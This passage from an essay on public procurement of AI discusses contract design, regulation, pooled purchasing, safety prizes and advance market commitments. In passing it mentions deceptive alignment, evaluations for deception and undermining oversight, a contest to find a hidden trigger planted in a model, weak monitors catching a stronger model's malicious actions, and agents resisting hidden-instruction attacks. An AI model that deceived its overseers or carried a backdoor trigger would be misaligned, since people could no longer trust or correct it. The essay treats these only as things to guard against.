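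Paying for outcomes would work better for frequent, visible errors, such as a wrong payment that the claimant disputes. Where the agency can observe effort, Yoo and Giannetti's other result favours a fixed reward, which is the single best contract if the seller dislikes risk. This supports paying the fault-finding firm a flat fee for an agreed amount of work.

### Leaving safety to regulators

A single agency may also be too small to influence how a large developer trains its models. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) reports a median value of about $1 million across more than 600 US state AI contracts. It also reports that 77 percent of the provisions in thousands of contracts from California, Florida and Utah were boilerplate and only 3 percent dealt with cybersecurity.

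Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows why a developer may do less safety work than its customers would jointly pay for. In the model, one developer serves several competing firms, and its safety work improves the product for all of them. Each firm negotiates its fee separately, and the developer captures only a share φ of the gain. If the firms pay by subscription and also do some safety work of their own, the developer's investment, as a fraction of the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit, is

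**φ^(1/(1−ρ))**

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's safety data carries over to the firms' own tasks. If φ and ρ are both ½, the developer invests a quarter of that amount. A moderate minimum standard for the developer's model then raises industry profit but not the safety of the finished products, because the firms cut back their own safety work to match. To make the products safer, a regulator would have to set the standard above the level the firms would reach anyway, and one that is too strict could drive the developer out of the market.

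Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. The case for regulation is probably stronger for such risks, because many of the victims would not be customers, so no purchase contract would protect them. A regulator can also require every developer to have $100 million in insurance or assets, which would change the gambler's behaviour more than anything in the agency's draft.

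But the agency can't wait for such rules. The June 2026 federal order on advanced models set up a voluntary review before release and, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes, disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August that the administration was nevertheless regularly preventing releases, on criteria it had not specified. Even a good regulator would be unlikely to test how the AI agent handles medical letters at one benefits office. The contract is therefore the better tool for governing how the agency uses models, though regulation is better for governing how developers train them.

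### Proposals to buy safer AI together

Several published proposals would use public money to offer developers a larger reward than one agency can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) suggests requiring developers to complete a government-designed evaluation and receive approval for release before they can win federal contracts. The evaluation would measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and might also cover deception and attempts to undermine human oversight. Because access to the whole federal market would depend on approval, a developer would have far more reason to manipulate the test than one selling to a single agency. The letter also proposes that reviewers step aside when their part of government is in a dispute with the developer,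 which is a sensible rule after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes that safer developers get priority in federal purchasing and that their customers get a tax credit of, say, 10 percent. Certification would cover robustness to hostile inputs, resistance to deceptive alignment (when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims), interpretability, and safeguards against autonomous misuse. On a $20 million contract, the credit would be worth as much as the agency's whole fee, but only to a buyer that pays tax.

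Arbel also proposes tax credits for safety research. Arbel acknowledges that developers might claim them for ordinary work on more capable models, but argues that an elaborate scheme to exploit a modest subsidy would be irrational. However, a developer could simply relabel work it was already doing, so the credit would depend on strict audits.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that agencies count a system's opacity as a cost when they compare bids. For example, an agency might treat a system that nobody can interpret as if it cost $1 million more than its price. According to the memo, this requires a ranking of systems by interpretability that doesn't yet exist.

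Prizes pay whoever solves a stated problem. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that they work best when nobody can predict the winner and anyone can verify the solution. One competition offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger its organisers had planted in a model. A funder could also offer a prize for a weak model that reliably catches a stronger one's malicious actions within a fixed computing budget. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment precisely enough for a technical prize, and warns that competitors will exploit badly written conditions.

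*pulling on ai safety with money* suggests having independent forecasters judge whether a new security measure reduces the risk of model theft. It also describes an XPRIZE competition in which several teams met the written criteria but failed a later subjective review, and nobody won the grand prize. The benefits agency can avoid a similar dispute by basing the fee only on the test result and leaving renewal entirely to the board.

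A prize rewards an invention once, but a buyer needs a system that stays safe. With an advance market commitment, buyers or donors promise to pay a good price for a product that meets a standard, which gives firms some confidence that they will recover their investment.

Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* explains that a promise to buy a product is most useful when the ordinary market would not pay enough for it. Delaney suggests committing to buy devices that restrict a data centre to running AI models rather than training new ones.

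Public agencies could make the same kind of promise about hidden instructions. Suppose 100 agencies each committed $200,000 a year to AI agents that resist 3,000 unseen attacks without a failure. Developers could then compete for up to $20 million a year, and the agencies would no longer negotiate for safety separately. The tester would have to write new attacks every year, and the agencies would have to stop paying for any system that began to fail.
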